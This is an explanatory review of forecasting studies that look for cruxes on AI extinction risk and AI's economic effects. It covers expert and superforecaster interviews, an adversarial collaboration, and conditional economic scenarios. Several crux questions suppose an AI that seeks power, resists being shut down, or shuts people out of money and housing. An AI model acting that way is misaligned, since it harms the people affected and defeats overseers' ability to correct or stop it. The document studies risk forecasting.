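McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each to find out whether interviews could produce better cruxes than forecasting websites do. The ultimate question was whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Interviewees named events, usually at three successive dates, that they considered at least 10 percent likely and that would greatly change their answer. These events form a conditional tree, a diagram that shows how each event changes the probability of what follows.

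The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters judged all of them at about a minute each, then a smaller set at about 20 minutes each. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant.

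The table gives the average percentage of the maximum VOI. Between four and six experts answered each question in their column.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, votes, housing or other essentials | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
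| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Compute spending is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
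| The US and China race at near parity, or investment is very high with no dominant company | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The best of the popular questions, on whether OpenAI will announce that it has solved superintelligence alignment, scored 0.28 percent with the superforecasters.

The ninefold advantage is probably too high as an estimate for all 75 questions. Most of the interview questions in the comparison had already done well in the quick round, whereas the researchers chose the platforms' questions for popularity. One superforecaster's answer also accounts for most of the score of the question about AI shutting people out of essentials. They gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Without this answer, the question's score would fall to about 0.5 percent and the overall advantage to roughly sixfold.

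Of the study's questions, the one in the bottom row comes closest to testing concentration, and neither group would change its risk estimate much on learning the answer. The experts found questions about 2050 to 2070 far more informative than questions about 2030, with average scores of 5.9 percent and 0.63 percent.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public version of the exercise, includes the first four questions in the table. Their deadlines are 2030 and 2050, so none is due to resolve yet. The revenue question looks likely to resolve positively, since AI companies' revenue has recently grown about threefold a year. Superforecasters gave this a 33 percent chance and experts 17 percent. On average, superforecasters said a positive answer would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 2.5, and experts said 1.2.

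### Looking for cruxes with an opponent

The dispute over AI risk in the 2022 tournament led to a smaller project in spring 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

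The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that AI risk received after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI can act autonomously and resist being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between their forecasts by about 5 percent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power.

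Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to different longer-term expectations. The groups disagreed about when AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Broader differences in outlook lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

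### Why good cruxes may not close a gap

Individual answers indicate a stronger link between events before 2030 and long-term risk than the 5 percent reduction suggests. At least half the people in each group had a question worth 5 to 10 percent of the maximum VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two people who each give a crux a 20 percent chance of happening. The concerned person, who puts the risk at 25 percent, would lower it to 6.2 percent if the crux happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it did not. The sceptic, who puts the risk at 1 percent, would raise it to 3.37 percent if the crux happened and lower it to 0.41 percent if it did not.

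Suppose both were thinking of the same event, perhaps an accident that convinces the sceptic of the danger and the concerned person that governments will now act. The gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to less than 3 if the event happens, and grows to 29 if it does not. The average gap, weighted by the event's 20 percent chance, is still 24.

If two people agree on how likely an event is, and the same person will have the higher estimate whether or not it happens, they cannot expect the event to narrow the percentage-point gap between their estimates. The expected narrowing comes from disagreement about the event's probability. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least worried participants made similar near-term forecasts, so a small expected reduction is unsurprising and only weak evidence that near-term events don't matter to either side.

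The disagreement is therefore mainly about what would follow from a given state of AI in 2030. Different worldviews could explain this, but some of it could be ordinary disagreement about the decades after 2030, which later evidence might settle. The medians were much closer over the next thousand years and for a wider range of outcomes that includes large falls in population or wellbeing, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group.

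Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. This is sensible if the peers change their minds in response to new evidence. But it also means a few people's change of mind could spread through a group, making its members' forecasts more correlated and their errors more likely to be shared.

### Economic forecasts under three rates of AI progress

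*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used conditional forecasts to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the study surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI capability in 2030, then forecast the economy under each.

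In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The table shows their median forecasts for around 2030.

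| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Yearly growth in labour productivity | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

The use of AI triples between the slow and rapid scenarios, but the wider economy changes much less. Economists mostly explained this by noting that earlier technologies, such as electricity, took decades to spread. Even for the late 2040s, their median growth forecast in the rapid scenario was only 3.5 percent, compared with 5.3 percent from the AI specialists.

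Karger and colleagues calculated that the difference between the rapid scenario and the other two combined accounts for 5.1 percent of the total variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.23. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides some of the effect of AI progress. A rough calculation from the medians for all three scenarios gives 8 or 9 percent, or a correlation of about 0.3.

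Differences between economists within a scenario accounted for another 16 percent of the variance. Karger and colleagues attribute only 0.3 percent to disagreement about AI progress, and nearly all the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how capable it will be. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may still be about AI, since two economists can imagine different versions of the rapid scenario, for instance with better or worse robots.

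The study also shows why separate survey answers can fail to reveal a link. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If one economist says 7 percent and another says 20 but they agree on everything else, their overall growth forecasts will differ by about 0.13 percentage points. Other disagreements would easily hide that effect, since the middle half of all the economists' growth forecasts runs from 2 to 3 percent. Economists who thought rapid progress more likely did forecast slightly higher growth, but their forecasts overlapped heavily with those of economists who thought it less likely.

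### Links between the cruxes

Most of these studies connect each crux to one final outcome. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on making experts' assumptions explicit, proposes using the mutual information between questions. This measure compares the probability of each combination of answers with the probability it would have if the questions were independent. If the probabilities are consistent, it equals the VOI formula above. It is also symmetric, so learning C reduces uncertainty about U by as much as learning U reduces uncertainty about C.

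One could make the same calculation for pairs of cruxes, such as a fast takeoff and hard alignment. Mutual information is never negative, so it would measure how strongly the two are correlated but not whether the correlation is positive or negative. Determining that would require the conditional forecasts themselves.

The essay points out that two questions can be nearly redundant for one person and distinct for another. Someone who thinks the response to any crisis depends on how competent institutions are will learn little from a second crisis after seeing the first, while someone who judges each crisis separately will learn from both. The number of independent uncertainties may therefore differ from one forecaster to the next.

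McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four top questions: mass deaths from AI, AI shutting people out of essentials, power-seeking AI and cheap pathogens. If all four events happened, the average estimate of extinction risk would rise about elevenfold, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times its starting level. Multiplying the average increases for the four events taken separately gives a factor of more than 1,400, which would push the risk above 100 percent. Much of this figure comes from individual forecasters whose very large increases dominate an average of ratios. Separate increases also can't be safely multiplied when one event makes another more likely.

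### Small samples, inconsistent answers and causes

The rankings of individual questions are unreliable because there were so few participants. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions' scores. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.25 percent in the main survey to 0.94 percent in the survey on combinations, largely because two people changed their minds. That is a larger change than most of the cruxes would have produced.

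Conditional forecasts are also easy to get wrong. Someone might give extinction a 1 percent chance, a crux a 20 percent chance, and extinction a 10 percent chance if the crux happens. The last two answers imply an extinction risk of at least 2 percent, which contradicts the first. Participants in the conditional-trees study often made this mistake at first, and the survey software prompted them to correct it. Karger and colleagues had to drop between 11 and 21 percent of economists' forecasts from their variance calculations because the implied distributions were impossible.

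Markets do not necessarily remove such inconsistencies. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a thinly traded play-money market based on the same cruxes, put the risk of extinction at 45 percent if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13 percent if they did not. It also put the risk at 13 percent if AI revenue kept doubling and 5 percent if it did not. The first pair implies an overall risk of at least 13 percent and the second implies at most 13 percent, so both can be right only if the shutdown is impossible and the doubling is certain.

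The mutual-information essay treats inconsistency as useful, on the grounds that a question is informative if thinking about it changes someone's mind. That makes sense for choosing what to discuss, but it can create false links between questions. Suppose someone first puts U at 10 percent, then thinks harder and says 13 percent whether or not C happens. The formula scores C at 1.4 percent of the maximum, as high as the superforecasters' score for cheap pathogens, even though the answer to C doesn't change the forecast for U.

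Even a consistent conditional forecast does not measure what C would cause. On average, superforecasters would lower their estimate of extinction risk if no capable and apparently aligned AI existed by 2070, probably because they would infer that no very capable AI existed at all. This does not imply that abandoning alignment research would make people safer. Karger and colleagues give a similar warning about their scenarios, since a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

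The two interpretations can even imply opposite changes in risk. Experts in the conditional-trees study would nearly double their estimate of extinction risk if AI shut many people out of essential services by 2030. A reader objected that such a warning might prompt governments to reduce the risk. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group, which included many of the same experts, did expect lower risk after a series of escalating accidents. The difference may come from the kind of accident or the tiny samples, but a forecaster could also believe both that an accident signals danger and that the reaction to it would reduce the risk.

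Scoring can test only some of these forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast that assumed C if C never happens, or check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to use the result. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether their risk estimates have changed as they predicted.
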